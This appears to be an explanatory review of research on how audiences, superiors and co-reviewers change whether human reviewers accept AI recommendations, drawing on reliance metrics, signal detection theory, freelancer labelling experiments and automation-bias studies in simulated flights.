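# How Other People Present Change Whether a Human Reviewer Accepts an AI's Recommendation

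## What it means to accept an AI recommendation, and who else may be present

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In medicine, hiring, air traffic control and other fields, oversight often consists of accepting or rejecting the system's recommendation. Explanations of why people follow AI advice usually focus on the technology, such as how transparent it is, or on the individual user. But *Would I regret being different?* (2025) points out that supervisors and peers also judge how an employee works, so the choice to follow an AI is partly social.

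In an invented case, a radiologist reads head scans with an AI tool that checks for fresh bleeding, and on one scan the tool reports none. The radiologist notices a faint bright line near the skull, which could be blood or a flaw in the image. Alone on a night shift, the radiologist compares the scan with an older one and overrules the tool. If a colleague at the next screen will read the same scan afterwards, the radiologist lets the "no bleeding" result stand. The radiologist also lets it stand, but with more doubt, if the head of the department is waiting at the door for the result and remarks that the tool has been very reliable.

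The image, the software output and the radiologist's training are the same in all three versions. A single-reviewer model, which represents human oversight as one person with a fixed chance of catching a bad output, would give the radiologist the same chance in each version.

### The reviewer and the third parties

The reviewer is the person who decides whether to follow the AI's recommendation. A third party is any other human, in the room or remote, whose presence, opinion or expected reaction the reviewer knows about. This includes an auditor whom the reviewer expects to check the decision, even if the auditor never opens the file. An auditor who samples decisions in secret doesn't count, because they cannot influence the reviewer's decision, though they may catch an error later.

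| Role | What this person does | In the scan room |
|---|---|---|
| Co-reviewer | Shares the checking and could also catch the error | The colleague who reads the same scan next |
| Peer with a view | Offers an opinion but has no duty to check | A radiologist passing by who thinks the line is blood |
| Subordinate | Speaks from a lower rank | A trainee who spotted the line first |
| Superior | Has authority over the reviewer | The head of department at the door |
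| Audience | Watches the decision or sees a record of it | A manager who receives a monthly count of overrides |
| Person affected | Lives with the result | The patient, or a relative |

Real workplaces contain several of these at once. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that organisations often distribute oversight across individuals, ranks and even other organisations. Their example also concerns bleeding on head scans: front-line radiologists review the AI's flags, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift in the system's performance. They treat these as roles rather than individuals, since one person can fill more than one. The senior radiologist is both a superior and an audience, and also becomes a co-reviewer when the department is short of staff. An experimenter who adds "a supervisor" to a task therefore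 adds rank and an audience together, and perhaps an opinion too, and will struggle to tell which of them made the difference.

An observer's role also doesn't determine whether their presence makes a reviewer more or less likely to accept the AI's recommendation. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) notes that a worker who always follows the AI may appear to put in little effort, while one who rarely follows it may appear resistant to new technology. The same manager with the same monthly count could therefore push one reviewer toward accepting recommendations and another toward rejecting them.

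### How researchers measure acceptance

A reviewer accepts an AI's recommendation when their final decision matches it. In systems that act unless someone stops them, the reviewer accepts a recommendation by letting it take effect.

The simplest measure of acceptance is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists it as the agreement fraction. It is easy to compute but reveals little about the AI's influence, because a competent reader and a competent AI will agree on most easy scans even if the reader never sees the AI's recommendation. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a person's reliance level as the probability that the final decision follows the AI, given that the AI's recommendation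 differs from the person's own.

To apply that definition, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's output. In many experiments, participants therefore answer, see the AI's recommendation, and answer again. The switch fraction is the share of first answers that they then change. If the recommendation appears together with the case, there is no first answer, so switches can't be counted. A drawback of asking for two answers is that a first answer heard by a colleague is a public commitment, which may be embarrassing to change. That problem would not arise at a workstation that shows the AI's output from the start.

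Where the answer is a quantity, researchers can measure how far it moves. The weight of advice is

(final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose the radiologist first estimates a bleed at 20 millilitres, the AI's estimate is 40, and the radiologist settles on 25. The weight of advice is (25 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.25, so the radiologist moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate. A value of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means the reviewer adopted the AI's estimate.

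This measure has weaknesses that matter more when other people are present. Averaging can hide how a reviewer uses advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from earlier research that someone who ignores the advice 70 percent of the time and adopts it fully the other 30 percent has a mean weight of 0.3, without ever having compromised. An audience could lead a reviewer to stop compromising and start accepting or rejecting advice outright, and the mean would not show the change. Some versions of the measure also ignore direction. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, like some other studies, uses absolute differences in the formula, so a radiologist who moves from 20 down to 15, away from the AI, scores the same 0.25 as one who moves the same distance toward it.

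The formula also can't identify whose advice moved the estimate. It works for any kind of adviser, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) counts a person, a group or an algorithm as one. If a radiologist starts at 20, a colleague says 30, the AI's figure is 40 and the radiologist moves to 30, the weight of the AI's advice is 0.5. But the radiologist may have ignored the AI and copied the colleague. Only a comparison with reviewers who saw the AI's figure alone, or heard the colleague alone, can separate the two influences.

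### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

None of these measures accounts for whether the AI was right. Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one.

Researchers define overreliance differently. If a radiologist's first answer was "no bleeding" and the AI agreed, but there was a bleed, what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts this as overreliance. A newer view does not, because the advice didn't change the radiologist's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the narrower view, counting overreliance only when a person starts out right and switches to wrong advice. Two experiments on the effect of an onlooker can therefore report very different rates of overreliance from similar behaviour.

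Guo and colleagues have a more fundamental objection, which is that the case-by-case definition can count reasonable decisions as overreliance. If an AI reads 100 scans and gets 95 right, and nothing in the other five reveals the error, a reviewer who accepts all 100 recommendations has done as well as anyone could. The definition still records five instances of overreliance. Guo and colleagues prefer to compare a person's overall level of reliance with that of a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information. The case-by-case definition is much easier to apply, which helps explain why it persists, but the number of wrong recommendations a reviewer accepts doesn't by itself show how many errors of judgment the reviewer made.

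Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking, is one possible cause of overreliance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two errors it causes. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, as when the tool reports no bleeding and the radiologist never looks closely. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the automation, in severe cases despite contradictory evidence. For example, the tool might flag a bleed, and the radiologist might order treatment even though an older scan shows that it is a harmless calcium deposit.

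The radiologist with the department head at the door fits neither description well. The radiologist looked, saw the line and had doubts. Accepting the AI's recommendation was wrong if the line was blood, but misplaced trust in the software may have contributed little to the decision.

### Sensitivity and the acceptance threshold

If a reviewer wrongly accepts more AI output when a superior is present, the reviewer may have become worse at telling good output from bad, or may be accepting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, distinguishes these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work to model how people take AI advice.

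The calculation needs two rates. H is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer follows, and F is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer follows. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes roughly 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The first quantity, d′, is sensitivity, which measures how well the reviewer tells right recommendations from wrong ones. When d′ is zero, the reviewer accepts both equally often. The second, c, is the acceptance threshold, which reflects how readily the reviewer accepts recommendations in general. It is negative when the reviewer leans toward accepting and positive when the reviewer leans toward rejecting. The rates below are made up and cover only cases where the AI's output contradicts the reviewer's own first reading.

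| Situation | Follows right advice (H) | Follows wrong advice (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Superior who favours the tool | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Colleague who distrusts the tool | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Colleague who points out useful detail | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |

The superior in the second row makes the reviewer accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, without making the reviewer better at telling them apart. The superior would therefore seem helpful to someone who looked only at the right recommendations and harmful to someone who looked only at the wrong ones. Only the colleague in the last row improves the reviewer's judgment.

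The sign of c in published figures depends on what counts as a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts a corrected error as a hit, rather than a followed recommendation, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. Published figures can also depend on a correction for small samples, because an experiment may contain only a few wrong outputs. If a reviewer accepts none of three, the acceptance rate is zero and z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, which gives 0.5 / 4, or 12.5 percent.

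A harder problem is that d′, when calculated from final decisions, does not measure what the reviewer privately noticed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which includes detecting that something is wrong, from intervention, which also requires authority and willingness to act. Suppose the reviewer in the first row, who objects to 69 percent of wrong recommendations and 31 percent of right ones, withholds every second objection in front of a superior, regardless of its strength. The acceptance rates become about 84 percent for right advice and 66 percent for wrong advice, and d′ drops from 1.0 to about 0.6, although the reviewer notices just as much as before. If the reviewer withheld only the weakest objections, the threshold would change but d′ would stay the same. A private rating of each output is probably the best way to find out whether the reviewer missed the errors or noticed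 them and didn't object.

### Why more acceptance can help or harm

Whether pushing a reviewer toward acceptance helps depends on whether the reviewer or the AI is right more often. Berger and colleagues give a formula for calculating this. It assumes that the reviewer's errors and the AI's are independent, and that a reviewer who already agrees with the AI does not change their mind.

Suppose the reviewer's own judgment is right in 70 percent of cases and the AI is right in 90 percent. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 630, only the AI is right in 270, and only the reviewer is right in 70. With the "alone" rates from the table, the reviewer ends up right in about 865 cases. With the rates for the superior who favours the tool, that rises to about 892. If the accuracies are swapped, so that the reviewer is right in 90 percent of cases and the AI in 70, while the pressure and the reviewer's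 sensitivity stay the same, the "alone" rates again give about 865 correct decisions, but the rates for the same superior give only about 824.

The best threshold for objecting also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* sets out the standard rule. If wrongly rejecting a good output is as serious as missing a bad one, and nine recommendations in ten are right, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely under a wrong recommendation as under a right one. If catching a bad output matters nine times as much, which is plausible for a missed brain bleed, the evidence need only be equally likely under either. So a third party who makes a reviewer more suspicious could improve decisions in one department and worsen them in another.

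Other people can shift a reviewer's sensitivity or threshold in four ways. Being watched causes image concern, which is worry about what one's behaviour signals to others. Sharing the task can cause social loafing, where people put in less effort because others are also responsible. Colleagues' opinions have informational influence when the reviewer treats them as evidence, and normative influence when the reviewer goes along to avoid standing out or disapproval. Rank creates an authority gradient, a difference in standing that makes it hard to contradict a superior. All four can operate at once in a group that must reach a joint decision with an AI.

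## How being watched changes reliance on AI

An audience is the simplest third party to study because it only learns about the reviewer, without giving an opinion on the case or helping to check it. It can learn a lot when the reviewer works with AI recommendations. Advice from a co-worker in a meeting leaves little trace, as *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* notes, but software keeps a lasting record that an auditor can easily read. For example, the head of a radiology department can count how often radiologists override the AI without being there when they do it.

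### Making reliance visible to an employer

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether such a count changes how people work. In July 2025 Almog posted a 30-minute image-labelling job on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and hired 450 people in the United States who had done similar jobs. One withdrew their data after the debriefing, leaving 449.

Each worker labelled 50 blurred photographs, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each choice the screen showed an AI's label. If the two labels differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's, but could not pick a third. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85 percent of the time, which was true, and that it sometimes missed images that look easy to people.

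The job paid $10. Workers knew that 30 percent of them would be offered the chance to repeat it for $20, and that a human resources (HR) specialist's scores would guide the choice. They also knew that the specialist had been told to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same AI-assisted task. Almog then randomly divided the workers into three groups, which differed in what the specialist would see or know. The percentages below for the two public groups combine the private group's figures with Almog's estimated effects.

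| Group | What the HR specialist sees or knows | Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Accuracy only | 30.5% | 79.1% |
| Public | Accuracy and how often the worker switched | 26.5% | 76.3% |
| Public with information | The same, plus an assurance that all candidates have a good track record | 25.9% | 76.5% |

The two public groups behaved so similarly that Almog combined them. They switched on 26.2 percent of images, 14 percent less often than the private group, and their accuracy was 76.4 percent. When the AI contradicted the worker, the public groups switched on 56 percent of images, compared with 64 percent for the private group. These workers gave up accuracy even though the specialist could also see it and had instructions to reward it.

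The public groups' extra effort did not make up for the loss. They spent about two seconds (10 percent) longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also did not choose more carefully which recommendations to reject. When they switched, they were right as often as the private group, but when they kept their own answer, they were right less often. When Almog simulated cancelling 14 percent of the private group's switches at random, the gain from having the AI shrank from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, close to the public groups' actual gain of 20.3.

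No worker was more accurate alone than the AI, so extra rejections were likely to lower accuracy. Even so, 24.7 percent of workers in the private group and 18.5 percent in the public groups did better with the AI's help than the AI did by itself.

Telling workers that an evaluator will see their switching rate may hint that the rate matters, whatever they are told about accuracy. This weakness is hard to avoid in the study's design. Employers give workers the same hint whenever they put override counts in a report.

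### The price of a visible switch

Almog models the worker's choice when their first answer differs from the AI's. Let p be the worker's confidence that their first answer is right, and κ the probability that the AI's answer is right. The worker switches to the AI's answer if p is below a cutoff, τ. A worker whose evaluator sees only accuracy should set τ equal to κ, and so follow whichever source is more likely to be right.

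Now let the evaluator's score, S, depend on both final accuracy, a, and reliance, r, which is the share of images on which the worker switched. The best cutoff becomes

τ* = κ − λ, where λ = −(∂S/∂r) / (∂S/∂a).

Here ∂S/∂a is the rate at which the score rises with accuracy, and ∂S/∂r is the rate at which it changes with reliance. For a worker exactly at the cutoff, one more switch would raise expected accuracy by κ − τ and reliance by one unit. The worker stops switching where the score gained from accuracy equals the score lost from reliance, so (κ − τ) × ∂S/∂a = −∂S/∂r. Dividing by ∂S/∂a gives the formula.

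λ is therefore the penalty, in units of accuracy, that the worker expects for each visible switch. When Almog later asked workers to rate one another, a point of reliance hurt a colleague's rating about 0.36 times as much as a point of accuracy helped it. With λ at 0.36 and the AI right 85 percent of the time, the cutoff falls to 0.49. A worker who is 60 percent sure of the first answer would then keep it, although switching would raise the chance of being right by 25 percentage points.

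If the evaluator rewards reliance, λ is negative and the worker switches to the AI's recommendation even when their own answer is more likely to be right. This could happen when a manager suspects that a worker who rarely relies on the AI is resisting new technology. Grimon and Mills (2025) may have studied a workplace closer to this case. They found gains from an algorithm in child protection, where managers encouraged staff to consult it in team meetings. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* suggests that this encouragement reduced the stigma of using the algorithm.

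In the model, any nonzero λ lowers accuracy. This assumes that an unobserved worker already sets the cutoff correctly. A reviewer with automation bias starts with a cutoff above κ, so a moderate penalty on reliance could improve that reviewer's decisions.

The accuracy loss is also too large to explain easily as an orderly change of cutoff. A worker who lowers the cutoff to κ − λ gives up only switches that would have added less than λ to expected accuracy. With λ at 0.36, each abandoned switch should lose at most 0.36 of a correct answer. In the experiment, workers made 4.3 fewer switches per hundred images and got 2.7 fewer images right, or about 0.63 of a correct answer per switch. They may have feared a much heavier penalty than they later imposed on others. Or their confidence may have been a poor guide to which of their answers were right, so that they could not tell which recommendations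 they could reject with little loss of accuracy. In that case, visibility made rejections nearly random, which lowered sensitivity as well as shifting the acceptance threshold.

### What the workers feared

Almog expected the assurance about track records to soften the effect. If workers worried that a high switching rate would make an unknown evaluator doubt their quality, knowing that the evaluator already considered it good should have reassured them. The assurance made no measurable difference. Workers probably read it, since they spent longer on the screen that contained it. Many said in a questionnaire that it raised the evaluator's expectations, and that they tried to meet them by using the AI less.

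Almog used the public comments that Upwork clients leave on freelancers' profiles to find out what workers thought heavy reliance on the AI would signal. After the task, each worker chose whether the comment about them would end with a sentence praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. Workers in the public groups also learned that the comment would state whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

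In the private group, 57.3 percent chose effort and 11.9 percent chose confidence. In the public groups, effort was still the most common choice at 48.7 percent, but confidence more than doubled to 25.8 percent. The 283 workers who answered a later questionnaire followed the same pattern. They rated confidence in one's judgment as the least important trait to signal to employers for work in general, but the most important for work with AI.

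When workers in the public groups chose their sentence, however, Almog reminded them that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers and that the sentence could help with this. The result is good evidence of which trait workers choose to emphasize once someone has raised the worry, but weaker evidence that they would have worried unprompted. At the request of the university's ethics committee, Almog also let workers object to having their AI use mentioned in the comment. About 30 percent did, which suggests real unease, and Almog removed the mention for everyone.

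### A stranger on a video call

The Upwork workers had a practical reason to care about the evaluator's opinion, because a second job depended on it. Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, removed that reason. Its 220 participants came from Prolific, a platform for paid research studies, and did the same kind of task for $7, plus $5 if their final answer in one randomly drawn round was right.

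Everyone then had to join a one- to two-minute video call, with the camera on, to hear whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew from the start that the researcher would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average. The money still depended on accuracy, not on what the researcher thought of them.

Expecting a review lowered switching from 44 to 39.5 percent of rounds, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.2 percent. Each group had 110 people. In the group expecting a review, 42 said they felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the other group. Only 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 in the other group, so some of them seem to have known that they were holding back.

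Almog estimates that when participants kept their own answers instead of switching to the AI's, they were right only about 25 percent of the time. This estimate assumes the AI was right in 85 percent of those rounds. The AI was probably less accurate when it disagreed with the participant, because a person and an AI who independently choose the same label out of 16 are usually both right. If so, the estimate for the participants' own answers would be even lower.

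Rejecting good advice cost little here, though, since a fall of 2.7 points in the chance of winning $5 is an average loss of about 14 cents. The experiment shows that people will give up some money to look better to a stranger, but not how much they would give up when a mistake is serious.

In an exploratory analysis of this sample, the fall in switching came almost entirely from participants who were not white. Their use of the AI dropped by 9.6 percentage points more than that of white participants, who showed no clear response. The larger Upwork experiment found no such difference by ethnicity, so the pattern may be specific to the first sample or to a face-to-face call.

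### Whether observers really think less of AI users

Hiding reliance on AI makes sense for a reviewer's career if visible reliance is penalized. To test whether it is, Almog had 93 of the rehired workers each rate 20 profiles of other workers. The profiles showed only accuracy and switching rate in the first job. Evaluators were more likely to be paired with someone they had rated highly, and they earned 25 cents for every correct answer their partner gave in the second job.

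Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point on a 100-point scale, and each extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36 points. Three additional switches therefore lowered the score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Almog detected an effect of reliance in the individual ratings of 70 evaluators, and the effect was negative for 69 of them. All of these evaluators had worked under the same kind of scrutiny.

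This penalty may reflect a reasonable judgement rather than prejudice. If two workers both finish with 80 percent accuracy, the one who switched less often either knew more at the start or chose better when to switch, so an evaluator might reasonably expect that person to do well again. The evaluators also all came from the public groups, so they had read the reminder that heavy AI use can worry employers. Both points make it harder to say how much workers would penalise reliance without prompting.

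Two other studies, as Almog summarises them, had similar results. Haiyang Yang and colleagues (2025) found that physicians judging fellow physicians in written scenarios rated those who relied on generative AI less favourably and assumed they had weaker clinical skills. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found experimental evidence that people in workplaces think less of colleagues who use AI. Both results suggest that the fear is well founded, and the physicians' ratings are especially relevant to the invented radiologist, whose reputation depends on looking clinically competent.

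Generative AI is not an exact match for tools that recommend a decision. It can produce a whole answer, so a colleague who uses it may seem to have handed over the thinking. With a tool that checks a scan for bleeding, the doctor visibly does more of the reading. Almog notes that such recommendation tools have been in use longer, so opinions about them are more settled. The penalty for following one could be smaller than for using a chatbot, or it might depend on a department's norms.

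### Audiences with a stake in the outcome

None of the images affected the HR specialist or the researcher on the call. Many real audiences care much more about the consequences of the decision than about how the reviewer reached it.

Some American courts give judges who set bail an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges' use of algorithmic recommendations changes systematically when they face more public scrutiny. Almog points out that this finding doesn't isolate the effect of judges' concern for their image, because scrutiny is greatest around re-election, when an elected judge's incentives also change.

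Scrutiny of outcomes could make a judge more willing to accept a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the algorithm can point to its low risk score, while a judge who overruled it has to defend the decision alone. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites Albright (2024), which found evidence that algorithmic recommendations may shield judges from blame in this way when they make visible mistakes. Accepting more recommendations might even improve decisions, since in a bail court studied in other research the paper cites, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

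Cover works only if the public is willing to shift some of the responsibility to the software. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) measured how much responsibility people assign to an adviser whose advice someone followed. After selfish advice, the average score was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. After advice to behave well, the scores were 37.5 and 35.0. People therefore seem to assign almost as much responsibility to an AI that gives bad advice as to a person who does. However, judging a selfish choice in an experiment is very different from judging an elected official after a crime.

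Managers who assess their own staff have an audience, because the employee will read the rating. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, Lin, Cheng and Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm for their study *Tough Ratings, Tougher Sell*. About 60 percent of the managers used the algorithm's recommendation when it was a high rating, compared with about 42 percent when it was a low one.

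The managers' reluctance to use low ratings was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was faulty. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, a conference paper on what appears to be an earlier version of the study, also attributes the gap to managers wanting to stay on good terms with subordinates. The employee in the experiment was fictional, so the gap might be larger with a real employee the manager works with.

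Lin and colleagues also tried to close this gap. Letting managers adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use a low rating, but letting them change how the algorithm weighed different kinds of customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63 percent. Managers who could change the weights felt that they understood how the algorithm reached its result, and the researchers attribute the increase more to that feeling than to a sense of control. It may also have given managers something to say to the employee, although the study did not test this.

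These managers accept one kind of output readily and resist another, depending on who will be upset, so they do not have a single acceptance threshold. An average acceptance rate of about 51 percent would hide this difference, as would a value of c calculated across all their decisions. The experiment also had no correct rating, so it cannot show whether the managers who rejected the harsh score were wrong about the employee.

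A patient may see the doctor disagree with the software or defer to it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) simulated a related situation, in which an AI stepped in to correct a human adviser. People still seemed to hold the human responsible, but the researchers inferred this from how much people trusted the adviser, the AI and the pair of them, without asking directly who was responsible. The AI was also right every time it stepped in, so the simulation does not cover a doctor who correctly overrules a faulty tool. If patients react similarly, a doctor cannot count on them to blame the software instead, and has less reason than the elected judge to accept its output as protection from blame.

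### When accountability increases checking

So far, an audience has mostly led reviewers to reject good advice or to favour convenient advice. Psychologists who study automation began from the more hopeful idea that people think more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, defines accountability as an obligation to explain and justify a decision.

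Students using an automated aid made many avoidable errors in a simulated flight task described in *Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA. In the task, 80 students tracked a target and watched gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were. When the aid failed to announce six events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. When it gave six wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have exposed the error.

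*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two parallel experiments on accountability in simulated flights, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check that it was functioning correctly and made fewer omission and commission errors.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers report that the accountability demands they imposed had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. The difference appeared only in a later analysis, which grouped pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more instruments, so the feeling may not cause the checking. The imposed demands may have added little because professional pilots already expect to answer for their errors.

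Accountability worked better with other participants. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, credits Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) with showing that accountability reduces omission and commission errors. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes lower rates of automation bias among people accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

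*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, but this gap disappeared when students were held accountable. This is roughly what better sensitivity would look like, since the accountable students seem to have stopped following the less reliable aid when it was wrong.

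Telling people that they are responsible appears to be less effective than making them answer to someone, because it gives them no audience and no conversation to prepare for. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which researchers stressed to users that the final decision was theirs, but this did not help.

In Wilkins's own experiment, half of the 40 participants expected an interview about how they had played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner, and they shared more with the partner than the others did. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which seems to report the same experiment, adds that they took more time. So people who expect to justify their decisions don't always cooperate less with a machine. But Wilkins told the other half that nobody was collecting data, which probably made them care less about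 the game. And the participants who expected an interview did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions than the others did.

Research on accountability between people may help explain why its effects vary. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), which found the largest benefits when people learned before deciding that they would have to account for themselves, and when the audience was unknown. People who know what the audience wants can supply it, while those who don't have to prepare for any objection, and the natural way to do that is to recheck the evidence. Almog's workers thought they knew what the HR specialist wanted, despite the instructions, and the managers had little doubt about what their employee would like to read.

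### What the audience sees and what the reviewer can check

These results could mean that the effect of being watched depends on what the audience sees. On this reading, reviewers accept fewer AI recommendations when the audience can see their reliance on the AI, and check more when it can see their accuracy. When the audience sees only the outcome, they lean toward whichever recommendation will be easiest to defend or least painful to deliver.

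The first part has the best support. In the Upwork experiment, the pay, the task and the evaluator's instructions were the same for everyone, and acceptance fell when the evaluator was also told the switching rate. The third part fits the managers well, but its fit to the judges is tentative.

The claim about accuracy is less certain. The specialist saw accuracy in all of Almog's groups, so the experiment cannot show what visible accuracy does by itself. It does show that visible accuracy did not cancel out the effect of visible reliance. The pilot results also complicate the claim. Pilots who checked more felt accountable for how they used the automation, which is close to being accountable for reliance, but they made fewer errors. An audience that will hear a reviewer's reasons may therefore have a different effect from one that reads a percentage.

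The tasks also differed in whether people could check the AI's advice. Students who became suspicious of the flight aid could look at gauges that were always right. People judging a blurred photograph had nothing else to consult, and in the video-call experiment, spending ten more seconds on a first answer was associated with slightly lower accuracy. The same worry about being judged might lead people to check the AI's advice in the flight task but simply reject it in the photograph task.

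The two kinds of experiment also count different mistakes. The flight studies counted omission and commission errors, so participants who only became more reluctant to follow the automation would appear to improve. Accountable participants also double-checked more, which suggests that they did more than become reluctant, but confirming this would require knowing whether they also rejected more of the aid's correct instructions. In Almog's experiments, the AI was more accurate than the people, so the same reluctance would appear as worse performance.

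The invented radiologist's situation falls between these cases. The radiologist can compare the new scan with an older one, as pilots could check gauges in the flight task, but the tool may also be more accurate than the radiologist on many scans. A monthly count of overrides would give the radiologist a reason to agree or disagree with the tool more often, depending on which the manager seems to prefer. A record of whether the radiologist opened the older scan before deciding would let the manager give credit for checking, whatever the decision.

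## How sharing the checking with a colleague changes effort

A co-reviewer shares the checking, unlike an audience, which only watches or judges the reviewer. Safety experts recommend shared checking for nuclear plants, chemical plants and cockpits, and a radiology department uses it when a second doctor reads the same scan.

The argument for adding a second checker comes from engineering, where duplicating a critical part is called redundancy. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten and neither affects the other, both fail together one time in a hundred. In general, n independent parts that each fail with probability q all fail together with probability qⁿ. By the same arithmetic, two people who each miss one wrong AI output in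 ten would both miss one in a hundred, if their misses were independent.

Multiplying the two checkers' miss rates is valid only if their misses are independent. Unlike brake circuits, colleagues may put in less effort because they know someone else is also checking. This is social loafing, which the political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted by Farnam Street, calls "social shirking". Two people can also miss the same error because it is hard to see, even when both are trying their best.

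Loafing has to be severe to cancel the whole benefit. If one person alone misses 10 percent of errors, a pair does better as long as each member misses less than √0.1, or about 32 percent. Each could miss three times as many errors as before, and the pair would still miss slightly fewer than one careful person.

### One or two students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka tested whether a second crew member protects against automation bias, using the simulated flight task from the earlier experiment with 80 students. This time 144 students took part, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. Over four flights, the automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

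In each pair, the pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot was equally responsible for watching the instruments, but also worked on a sheet of 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio duties.

There were reasons to expect either result. According to Robert Zajonc's 1965 theory, the presence of other people strengthens whatever response comes most readily, so a partner should help students who already have a habit of watching the gauges. But Harkins and Szymanski (1989) found that people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen.

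In Skitka's experiment, having a second person made no significant difference to the number of errors. Across pairs and solo students combined, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. These averages allow a rough estimate of what independent checking would have achieved. Two independent students who each missed 31 percent of the unannounced events would both have missed only about 0.6 of the six, and they would both have followed about 1.8 of the six wrong instructions. With 48 pairs and 48 solo students, the experiment was large enough to detect improvements of that size, though a reduction of half an error could easily have gone undetected.

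Training reduced commission errors more than having a partner did. Students taught only that they could verify the aid's instructions made an average of 3.84 commission errors, those taught that they must verify them made 3.31, and those taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them made 2.59. None of this training reduced omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen did not reduce either type of error.

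Lower effort, distraction and unvoiced doubts could all have cancelled the benefit of a second person, so the result does not show that the students were loafing. The co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and a co-pilot who noticed a problem still had to persuade the pilot to act. Nobody recorded how often the students looked at the gauges.

Skitka's colleagues at NASA ran a parallel experiment with two-person crews of professional pilots, and automation bias remained a problem there too. No pilots flew alone, so the experiment cannot show whether a solo pilot would have done better or worse than a crew.

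### Counting the checks

Experiments at the Technical University of Berlin by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey and colleagues (2013) measured checking directly. People who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same automated system checked it less often than people working alone and ran a higher risk of omission errors. But the solo participants checked so thoroughly that a pair had little room to do better.

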